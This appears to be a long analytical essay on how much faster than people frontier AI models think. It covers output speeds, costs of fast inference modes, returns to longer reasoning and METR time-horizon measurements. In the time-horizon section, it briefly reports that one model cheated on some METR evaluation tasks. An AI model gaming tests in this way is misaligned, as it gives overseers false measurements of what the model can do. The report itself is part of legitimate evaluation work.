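A person who concentrates for six hours a day, five days a week, works 30 of the 168 hours in a week, so a machine that never stops gains another factor of 5.6. With that factor included, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast would be 1,260 times faster than a person who speaks and 4,700 times faster than one who types, although hour for hour the same service is 110 times faster than inner speech. A machine that thought at human speed would gain just as much from working without a break, so this gain belongs in an estimate of how much a machine gets done in a month, not in the speedup factor.

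Models can read faster than they write, because all the tokens of a document exist before the model starts and it can process them in parallel. VentureBeat described a test in which Kimi K2.6 received 10,000 tokens of input, reasoned about them and wrote a 500-token answer. This took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras chips and 163.7 seconds on the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot. A person who reads four words a second would need 31 minutes for the input alone. The model therefore read more than 300 times faster than a person on Cerebras and more than 11 times faster on Moonshot's service, even if all the reasoning and writing time is counted as reading time. A research task that consists mostly of reading papers should speed up by more than the figures in the table.

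Output speeds also leave out the time a model spends reasoning, hidden from the user, before it answers. Artificial Analysis defines output speed as the tokens received each second after the first piece of the response arrives. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. If it reasons at 103 tokens a second, it generates as many as 24,000 tokens in that time, which a person would need two hours to say aloud. Whether those four minutes contain two hours of thinking depends on how much thinking a token represents.

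### Whether tokens measure thinking

The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes a study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They gave the same problems to human volunteers and to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. The problems were of seven types, including arithmetic and intuitive reasoning, with many examples of each. The researchers measured people's response times in milliseconds and counted the tokens in the models' chains of reasoning. They did not time the models, because a model's time depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes.

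Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within each type of problem and across types. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid, took the most of both. Nobody had trained the models to match people in this way, and Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking".

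This is good evidence that a model's token count tracks how much thinking a problem requires, at least for short puzzles. It supports one assumption behind the conversion, that a model doesn't use tokens at random. But the speed argument also depends on how many tokens correspond to an hour of human thinking, and a correlation can't establish that. If a model used ten times as many tokens on every problem, the correlation with human times would be the same.

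The exchange rate enters the calculation like this:

speedup factor = output speed ÷ tokens the model needs for one second of human thought

A model that generates 53 tokens a second is 5.3 times faster than a person if it needs 10 tokens to do what the person does in a second. If it needs 100 tokens, it takes almost twice as long as the person. The comparison with speech assumes that the model needs 3.3 tokens, the number a person could speak in that second. A model will need more tokens if it explores many dead ends, and may need very few if it recalls an answer from its training data.

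There is also some reason to doubt that a model's words are its thinking. De Varda pointed out that the models' reasoning often contains errors and nonsensical passages even when the final answer is correct, and so suspects that the real computation happens in an abstract form, much as people don't need language to think. If so, comparing a model's tokens with a person's words compares two by-products of thinking. The token count could still rise and fall with the amount of work, as the study found, but dividing it by the speed of speech would have no particular meaning.

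Applying the puzzle results to research is a further extrapolation. A researcher can be stuck on a problem for a month, which no volunteer in a timed session was, and the study provides no basis for estimating how many tokens that month is equivalent to.

### Timing whole tasks

Timing complete tasks avoids the exchange rate, since the number of tokens a model used no longer matters. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports such a test by Cerebras, which has an obvious interest in the result. The company ran Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that usually require a PhD in the subject. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Claude Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy.

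Cerebras dates the Fable run to July 13–15, which is at most 72 hours, so the totals are probably sums over questions that ran in parallel rather than elapsed time. If so, the average question took 16 seconds on Ultrafast and 113 seconds on Fable 5.

Ultrafast finished the exam seven times faster than Fable 5. Calculating a speedup over people requires guessing how long an expert would take. If an expert takes ten minutes a question, Ultrafast is 37 times faster and Fable 5 is 5 times faster. If the expert takes half an hour, the figures are 112 and 16. These are averages over questions from every field, and an expert might never be able to answer a question outside their own field, which is a difference in knowledge rather than speed.

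Er put Ultrafast's token output speed at 11 times that of Fable 5, but Ultrafast finished only seven times faster. Different models can generate different numbers of tokens to reach the same answer, so finishing times depend on output length as well as speed.

How much a model writes can matter more than how fast it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon generate 103 and 110 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its Intelligence Index took Fable 5.2 about 44 minutes and Neon about 21. If Fable 5.2 wrote at its measured speed for the whole 44 minutes, it produced about 270,000 tokens, which would take a person 23 hours to say aloud. It also scored higher than Neon, so the extra tokens may have helped. If the average task would take an expert an eight-hour day, Fable 5.2 would be 11 times faster than the expert, although it generates words 31 times faster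 than a person talks.

Cerebras compared two services running GPT-5.6 Sol with identical weights and settings on tasks from GDP-Val, a collection of professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents. The faster service, Ultrafast, generated tokens up to 14 times faster than the standard service and finished the tasks 5.6 times faster.

The missing speed went to everything that isn't token generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the announcement of a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, gives a formula for how long a task takes:

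duration = output tokens ÷ output speed + input tokens ÷ reading speed + time running tools + network delays

Tools here are the other programs a model calls on, such as a search engine, a database or the test suite for a piece of code. A faster model doesn't make a test suite run any faster. If Ultrafast really delivered its full factor of 14 on the GDP-Val tasks, then out of every hour on the standard service about 53 minutes went on writing tokens and 7 minutes on the rest. The faster service cut the 53 minutes to just under 4 and left the 7 alone, for a total of about 11. With infinitely fast token generation the task would still take 7 minutes, so the gain could never exceed a factor of about 9. (If the average gain in token speed was less than 14, the fixed part was smaller and the limit is higher.)

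Engineers can loosen that limit. While building Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed was only part of the delay, so it reworked its software to cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's machine and its servers by 80%. Engineers can reduce the overhead of many tools in the same way, but they have less control over how long a program takes if it needs an hour to simulate something complicated.

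Work that a model does through a screen involves the most waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer as an office worker would. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Astra's standard output speed is 54 to 71 tokens a second, and Sol's is about 54. Faster output alone could have cut the 75 minutes to 57 at best, so at least 17 of the 35 minutes saved came from something else, most likely fewer or shorter steps.

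OpenAI says its own researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but with its faster service, Ultrafast, they are moving towards several rounds in one working day. This is an impression from the company selling the service, and "several" is well below 14.

### A range for today's speedup factor

For frontier models at standard speed, a reasonable estimate is that they work about 5 to 30 times as fast as a person on tasks that involve only reading, reasoning and writing. The low end comes from the exam, assuming an expert needs ten minutes per question, and the high end comes from comparing the fastest standard models with speech. The same two methods give about 30 to 200 times for the fastest services running large models. Tasks with a lot of tool use fall near or below the bottom of each range.

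Both ranges assume that the model can do the task as well as the person, which is premise 1. They are also averages, and the speedup varies widely within them. A model can sometimes save a researcher a week by producing a relevant theorem in a few seconds, but it gives no speedup when it repeats the same steps without making progress.

No frontier model in 2026 can think thousands of times faster than a person, though physics very probably permits that speed. Claims that current systems are this fast have to count the nights and weekends the machine works, measure people's thinking by how fast they type or produce finished pages, or refer to much smaller models, such as the one Taalas built into a chip.

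Even at the lower figures, a model would get through a researcher's year of thinking in 2 to 13 days at standard speed, and in 8 to 52 hours on the fastest services. This assumes that the researcher concentrates for 30 hours a week, or 1,560 hours a year, that the model never has to wait for a tool or an experiment, and that someone pays for it to run without a break.

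## What it costs to run a model faster

A year of human-equivalent thinking from a leading AI model costs between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of dollars, depending mostly on how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. Running the model faster costs more per token, and any given hardware has a maximum speed regardless of price.

### Why shared chips make tokens cheap

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token. Batching lets it use each read for many users' requests.

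Suppose a provider runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, on a single H100 that rents for $2 an hour. Reading all 70 gigabytes takes 21 milliseconds, so a user gets at most 47 tokens a second. With one user, a million tokens take almost six hours and cost about $12. With 300 users, the chip still reads the weights once every 21 milliseconds, and it can do the arithmetic for all 300 in that time. A million tokens then cost 4 cents. This assumes the chip reaches its ideal speeds and leaves out the memory each user's own text takes up.

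The calculation follows the simplest case in Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper that models the trade between speed and cost:

time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (arithmetic per token × number of users ÷ arithmetic speed)

chip time per token = time per token ÷ number of users

Up to about 300 users, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so each extra user adds almost nothing to the cost. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer, and extra users slow everyone down without making tokens any cheaper.

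Real systems save less than perfect sharing would allow. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests on medical language models in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6 instead of 6.

In this simple case a provider can't sell faster output, because a user gets 47 tokens a second whether there are 299 other users or none. Speed starts to trade off against cost when the provider splits the model across several chips.

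### The curve of cost against speed

Splitting the model shortens the reading but adds time for the chips to exchange results. Davies and colleagues used a fixed delay for each exchange, while in Erdil's model the delay grows with the number of chips:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + size of weights ÷ (chips × memory speed)

For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with four exchanges each and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, the formula gives:

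| H100 chips | Reading weights | Waiting for exchanges | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips. A provider that used four times as many would pay more, and the model would run slower. Larger models need more chips to reach their top speed, and that speed is lower. By the same formula, GPT-4 would peak at 56 tokens a second on 173 chips, if an unofficial description of its design is right.

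Up to that peak, the formula implies that the fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil regards this as unrealistic because the formula leaves out how much data the chips exchange. They have to pass along intermediate results for every user in the batch, so the exchanges take longer when the batch is large. The provider can shorten them by serving fewer users at once, but then fewer users share the cost of reading the weights.

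Erdil's full model includes this effect and speculative decoding. In it, DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently at 116 tokens a second per request, with 54 H100s serving 247 requests at once for $1.10 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 215 tokens a second, with 14 H100s serving a single request. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $36 per million tokens, which is 33 times as much for less than twice the speed.

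Measured costs also rise steeply near a system's limit. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, increasing the speed per user from 74 to 99 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200 system raises the hardware cost from $0.08 to $0.33 per million tokens, counting input and output together. The same increase on AMD's MI355X, which is further from its limit, raises the cost from $0.18 to $0.26, so the Nvidia system is cheaper at 74 tokens a second but not at 99.

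Long texts make speed more expensive, because the model stores intermediate results for every token of its context (the text it takes into account) and reads them back each time it writes a new one. Every user's context is different, so batching can't spread this cost. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights. With a context of 100,000 tokens, it reads 36 gigabytes of stored results for each new token, which adds about $6 per million tokens however many users share the chips. DeepSeek-V3 stores its results more compactly and would read about a sixth as much. A researcher's train of thought is a long context, so this cost applies directly to the speed argument. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists several Nvidia systems that run DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user on short inputs, for between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens. In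 a test that imitates long sessions of agent work, none of the four systems with results reached that speed.

Better hardware raises the speed available at any given cost, but slowly. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia chips and found that each new one raised that speed by about 25%. At that rate, Bostrom's plan of waiting for faster hardware would take 31 generations to make a model 1,000 times faster. Chips with a different design can bring larger gains, as Cerebras has shown by keeping the model's weights on the processor.

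### What speed has sold for

In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times faster than normal, at six times the usual price (Willison 2026, *Claude*). By November, Anthropic charged twice the usual rate for the same speedup on a more capable model (*Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI's Ultrafast runs GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times the speed for six times the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

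| Service | Speedup, up to | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode (November 2026) | 2.5 | $40 | $80 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (November 2026) | 8 | $50 | $300 | 6 |

OpenAI advertises that fast mode on GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but it guarantees only 80 tokens a second, which is about 1.5 times the standard speed.

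For a fixed amount of thinking, a buyer's cost is multiplied by the price ratio in the last column. The increase is larger for a buyer who keeps the model running all day, because the faster model also uses more tokens per hour. Ultrafast uses eight times as many tokens per hour at six times the price per token, so it costs 48 times as much per hour.

None of these prices measures what speed costs the provider. Anthropic's surcharge fell by two thirds in nine months for the same speedup, which could mean that its costs fell, it had set the February price to ration scarce chips, or it now accepts a smaller margin. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra through February 2027 and six times from March 1. The cost of running the chips will presumably not double overnight, so at least one of those prices must be a poor guide to it. Scarcity probably affects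 prices too, since OpenAI admitted only selected customers when it first offered Ultrafast in August and planned to expand access as capacity grew.

### The price of a subjective work-year

A work-year of 2,000 hours contains 7.2 million seconds. If a person thinks at 1 to 3 tokens a second, roughly the range from typing to talking, a model has to write 7.2 to 21.6 million tokens to match a year of that thinking. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard price, those tokens cost about $290 to $860.

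But after each tool use, a model doing research also has to read the whole session so far as input for its next step. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 100 read for each one written. Anthropic stores the results from earlier steps and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse them, compared with $8 for new input. The reading would add about $150 to the cheapest work-year if it were all charged at the lower rate, and nearly $6,000 at the full rate.

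The true figure lies in between and can be estimated from the cost of whole tasks. An average task in those tests cost $26.54. The model could write about 270,000 tokens during a task, which would cost $11, so the other $15 or so must have gone on reading. Including the reading, each million tokens written costs about $97, so the work-year costs between $700 and $2,100.

These figures still depend on the guess that a person thinks at 1 to 3 tokens a second. The last two rows of the table are instead based on a guess about how long an expert would take to do an average test task.

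| Assumption | Tokens written per work-year | Cost of writing | Cost including reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person thinks at 1 token a second | 7.2 million | $290 | $700 |
| A person thinks at 3 tokens a second | 21.6 million | $860 | $2,100 |
| An average test task takes an expert eight hours | 68 million | $2,700 | $6,600 |
| An average test task takes an expert one hour | 545 million | $22,000 | $53,000 |

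Fast mode would double every figure, provided that the charge for reused input also doubles. Other uncertainties are larger. If the model fails nine times out of ten and has to start again, a work-year costs ten times as much, and the figure in the last row rises above half a million dollars. The table also leaves out other research costs, such as computing time for simulations.

A researcher with a $100,000 salary costs about 50 to 140 times as much as the model in the first two rows, but only twice as much as in the last. The widely repeated claim that machine thinking is practically free therefore depends on how many tokens it takes to match a given amount of human thought. A model that can do the work is still cheaper than the person in every row, at least if it succeeds on the first attempt.

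### One fast mind or many copies

If a mind runs *s* times faster and each of its tokens takes *c* times as much chip time, it uses as many chips as *s* × *c* minds running at normal speed. Ultrafast runs eight times faster and costs six times as much per token. If prices reflect chip time, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could replace each Ultrafast mind with 48 normal-speed copies, which together would produce six times as many tokens in the same time.

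Whether many copies or one fast mind is the better choice depends on how much of the work has to be done in order. Suppose that a fifth of a project consists of steps that each need the previous step's result, and that the rest divides perfectly. The copies finish the divisible part 48 times faster but the other fifth no faster, so they complete the whole project 4.6 times faster. The fast mind completes it eight times faster.

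| Share of the work that must be done in order | 48 copies | One mind at 8 times the speed | Switching between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 times faster | 8 times faster | 38 times faster |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 8 times | 24 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 8 times | 14 times |

The copies and the fast mind do equally well when the share of the project that must be done in order is (*c* − 1) ÷ (*s* × *c* − 1), which here is about 11%. If the fast mind runs at ten times the speed, this break-even share can't be above 10%, however much the speed costs. When 10% of a project must be done in order, copies need a tenth of the original time for that part alone, and the fast mind can finish the whole project in the same time.

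The last column assumes that the laboratory runs one fast mind when the work has to be done in order and 48 copies when it can be divided. This beats both other choices in every row. It should be feasible where the fast service runs on the same chips as the normal one. Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model in a configuration that puts speed ahead of cost efficiency. Switching costs money because the two modes don't share stored results, so the model has to read some or all of its context again as new input. At Fable 5.2's fast rate, reading a full context of a million tokens costs $16, which is trivial if the laboratory switches once a day but not if it switches every minute.

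The case for running a model faster gets much weaker near the limit of the hardware. By SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB200, one copy of a model running at 99 tokens a second uses as many chips as five or six copies running at 74. The faster copy is only a third faster, so it finishes sooner than the slower copies working together only if about 70% or more of the work has to be done one step after another.

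Each fast copy of a model also costs less to run when several share the same chips. Ultrafast's price is probably based on several users sharing the chips, and a laboratory that ran only one fast copy would lose that saving. In Erdil's DeepSeek-V3 example, much of the 33-fold rise in cost comes from serving one request at a time. So in practice, a laboratory is more likely to be choosing between ten fast copies and several hundred normal ones.

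The comparison so far concerns a single project. If the laboratory has 48 unrelated problems of equal size, the copies solve all of them in the time the fast mind takes to solve eight. The laboratory should then choose copies unless it needs some answers early, which it might if each answer determines the next question or a competitor is close behind. But copies working on one problem will get in each other's way and repeat each other's work, so 48 of them will get less done than the table assumes.

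### Whether buyers will want speed

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, has predicted that buyers will mostly spend on quality rather than speed. In an online discussion when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, Barnett pointed out that many people chose it over GPT-3.5 even though it was slower. Barnett expected people to keep accepting delays for better answers as models take on larger and more complex problems. For the most complex tasks behind important economic decisions, Barnett guessed that models would end up running within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed, and that some very important work might even run slower than a human. Barnett called the guess speculative and granted that physics could favour either outcome.

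Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of a model's size if the model uses every weight for every token, so a model 100 times larger runs at a tenth of the speed. Later developments mostly fit the prediction. Fable 5.2 scored highest in Artificial Analysis' tests but ranked 72nd of 73 models for speed and last for cost. Today's speedups, 5 to 30 times at standard speed and up to about 200 times on the fastest services, are also close to Barnett's range.

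Another participant in the discussion objected that this could not last once AI was driving very rapid growth. If the economy doubled every few weeks, people or machines would have to design and build structures extremely fast, and the thinking behind them would have to be faster still. The objection is reasonable, but its premise is the explosive growth that people often use the speed argument to predict.

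Fast modes raise a more immediate difficulty for Barnett, because the buyer pays more to run the same model faster, with no loss of quality. If longer thinking helps, the buyer can also turn speed into quality by having the model do more thinking before the deadline. Barnett could reply that the money would still buy more quality if spent on a larger model or on several attempts at the problem.

Some buyers evidently care about speed far more than others. Erdil tried to infer how much buyers value speed from the speeds that providers offered in 2024, and the best fit was that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If that were true of every buyer in 2026, a speedup of 2.5 would make a token worth almost 16 times as much, and nobody would buy the standard service when fast mode costs only twice as much. OpenAI also sells slower service at a discount. Customers who can wait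 two hours for an answer pay 30% less than the standard rate, and those who can wait eight hours pay 40% less.

Speed seems to matter most to people waiting at a screen. Anthropic recommends fast mode for tasks such as live debugging, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* similarly advises against using fast mode for large jobs that nobody is waiting for. The speed argument is about long independent work, where these companies currently see the least need for speed. That could change if models come to do most of a research programme, since every slow step would then delay other models' work.

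### How cost changes the argument

Cost does not refute the argument at the speeds now on sale. Running a model eight times faster costs six times as much for the same output, which a laboratory that pays researchers' salaries could afford for its most important problems. Running all its work at that speed would be much harder to afford, because the same chips would produce a sixth as much thinking.

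No provider sells a frontier model sped up by a factor of 1,000 at any price. Current prices can't be extrapolated to that speed, because on existing chips the cost rises without limit before reaching it. Going beyond the limit of existing chips takes new hardware, such as Taalas's chips, which have the model wired in. Most of the cost of such a chip comes before it produces its first token, and since Anthropic and OpenAI now replace their best models within months, it would have little time to earn that cost back.

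Today, money can buy a great deal of thinking at moderate speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. At 3 tokens a second per person, that equals 170 million to 7 billion people thinking without a break. The range is fortyfold because the chips generate fewer tokens a second when the context is longer, so long research sessions would be near the bottom of it.

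The thousand years of thought promised in older versions of the argument would cost $700,000 to $2.1 million on Fable 5.2 at standard speed, including reading. This estimate counts each year as 2,000 hours of work at 1 to 3 tokens a second. A thousand copies could finish in 19 to 58 hours, while a single copy would need two to seven years. Moving the single copy's work to GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service, at about 500 tokens a second, would cut the time to between five and a half months and a year and four months, but the output alone would cost $2.2 million to $6.5 million. A laboratory can therefore already afford a thousand subjective years in under three days, but only as a thousand separate years run in parallel.

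## Controlled tests of whether longer thinking keeps producing results

In 1993 Vinge doubted that a thousand years of fast thinking would bring a dog to any human insight. His doubt challenges premise 4, that long thinking keeps producing results. Faster hardware gives a mind more thoughts per day, but the extra thoughts don't help if that mind is incapable of thinking of the answer.

The dog is an extreme case. Under premise 1, the machine has the abilities of a human researcher, and people got from stone tools to calculus without any great change in their brains. But that took many generations, with writing, teaching and a steady supply of new minds. Vinge thought a single mind whose capacity never grew would, within a few millennia, turn into something like "a repeating tape loop".

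Nobody can test these intuitions at the scale Vinge had in mind, but researchers can run a small version of the test on language models by keeping a model fixed and changing only how long it thinks.

### What each doubling adds

The simplest way to make a model think longer is to stop it from finishing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which software blocks the marker that ends the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model carries on. Scores rose clearly with thinking time. When the researchers blocked the marker two, four and then six times, the trend continued, but only to some extent.

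Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, went much further. They gave a model with 36 billion parameters 456 hard problems from programming competitions. For each problem, the model wrote a program and checked it eight times. If any check found a fault, the model rewrote the program in response to one of the objections, for up to 16 rounds. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

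| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% | |
| One chain with a few rounds of revision | 160,000 | 49% | 11 points |
| One chain with up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55% | 4 points |
| 16 separate chains with up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% | 1.5 points |

Even if every doubling of thinking time brought the same gain, very long thought would add little for the time it took, since going from one year to two would help no more than going from one hour to two. Here the gain per doubling shrank, and the single chain stopped improving at about 500,000 tokens. A person thinking at 1 to 3 tokens a second, the range used earlier, would take 46 to 139 hours to think that many tokens, or about one to three and a half working weeks. The chain of dependent steps was shorter than 500,000 tokens, because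 the eight checks in each round don't depend on one another.

Part of the slowdown comes from the way the test is scored. Nobody can solve more than 100% of the problems, and the ones left at the end are the hardest. The later thinking solved fewer additional problems, but that doesn't prove it was of lower quality.

Zhang and colleagues also found that during training, the model's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. Training was improving the model at the same time, so this apparently steadier return reflects better thinking as well as longer thinking.

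Returns may also differ between models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggested in December 2026 that some models make better use of extra tokens than others. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered this still unconfirmed hypothesis to explain why OpenAI's figures for predicting text had broken from their trend while two broader measures of ability had not.

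### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The simplest task is to count the fruits someone has when the prompt lists an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, so the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. Its reasoning would identify the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant details.

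DeepSeek R1 did far worse, falling from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions. But in this version of the test, the model chose how long to think, and the researchers ranked its five answers to each question by length. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case the extra length did not cause the confusion. On a set of logic puzzles, Opus 4 did better when the researchers asked for more thinking, yet its longer answers were less accurate when it chose the length itself. The drop on the fruit questions is stronger evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the amount of thinking.

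Another task was to predict grades from a set of clues. Some models started from sensible assumptions but reasoned their way to plausible but wrong clues. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. The result is awkward for the speed argument because outside data, rather than more thinking, corrected the models' reasoning.

These 2025 models reasoned for thousands of tokens, not millions, and Gema and colleagues found no such drop on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their tasks to bring out harm from longer thinking, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it happens in research.

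### One long chain or many short ones

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that several independent chains totalling 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers kept extending to the same length. Extending the single chain sometimes lowered its accuracy. If long thinking accumulates, the single chain should have done better. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that no earlier work had shown models without special training to give better answers in sequence than in parallel. It attributes this to "attractors", answers that a chain keeps returning to instead of exploring, as in Vinge's tape loop but on a much shorter timescale.

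Zhang and colleagues found that the single chain did better, solving 49% of the problems at 160,000 tokens, compared with 45% for separate attempts with the same total. Their model had special training in checking and revising its work, and each new round started from a specific objection to the last attempt.

Whether longer reasoning beats voting among several attempts also depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on carrying out long series of steps. It compared a model that reasoned in writing with one that didn't, but that made several tries at each step and took the majority answer, using roughly as many tokens in total. Reasoning in writing helped a great deal, while voting helped only slightly. In mathematics, by contrast, voting among separate attempts has been hard to beat.

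The most likely explanation is that a long chain helps when each stage produces something new for the next to work with, such as a fault to repair or a result to build on. A model merely told to keep thinking has nothing new to work with, so it tends to repeat itself. Even the chain that Zhang and colleagues trained for revision eventually stopped improving, and starting 15 other chains then solved more problems.

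This counts against the idea of a thousand years of unbroken thought, with each year building on the last. It doesn't count against speed itself, because a fast mind can also abandon an approach and start again, and can do so 16 times in a row before a slow mind has finished once.

### Tasks that take people days or weeks

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, is the best-known comparison of people and models given equal time. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making GPU code run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32. The experts therefore overtook the agents somewhere between two and eight hours, probably closer to eight.

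The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted, so no single attempt lasted 32 hours. Still, the people gained more from extra time than the models did, which is the opposite of what would support the speed argument.

METR's main measure is now the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
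2. A model attempts the same tasks, normally six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. A thousand one-hour problems are not equivalent to one thousand-hour task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

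By mid-2026 the tasks were nearly too short to measure what the models could do. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

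In November, METR published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press coverage that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind these results are estimates.

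*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model without letting it reason in writing ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) and found that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full horizon of a working week, taken as 40 hours, is 60 to 160 times longer. Written thinking accounts for only some of that gap, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and a model working on a week-long task can also use tools.

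Two reanalyses of METR's earlier data suggest caution about the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a trend that includes the easier range may not reliably predict progress on longer tasks.

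People very probably now need several days to overtake models on tasks with checkable answers, up from less than eight hours. This is an inference from time horizons, which don't compare people and models on equal time budgets as RE-Bench did.

People still do better than models on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its researchers to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came close to the required standard and models from a year earlier fell clearly short. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

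Evidence from the AI companies is mixed. OpenAI announced in September (*Research acceleration*, 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

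Reliability explains part of this difference, because a model can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail more than a fifth of those that take half an hour. The rest is probably because METR's older tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a real assignment often depends on things that only the person's colleagues know.

### Whether a failed problem stays failed

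Suppose one researcher solves a hard problem in a month, and a less able one has worked on it for twenty years without success. Few people would expect the second researcher to solve it in the next twenty. If minds generally work like this, thinking time helps only up to a point, and a fast mind just reaches that point sooner.

One objection is that twenty more years is only a single doubling. If progress depends on the logarithm of time, a fair test would be whether someone who failed in 100 months could succeed in 10,000. Nobody has been able to run that test, because it would take more than 800 years.

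Models offer some evidence, because they can attempt the same problem many times. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were mostly bad luck, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. But GPT-5 made only six attempts at each task, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of success would still fail all six about half the time.

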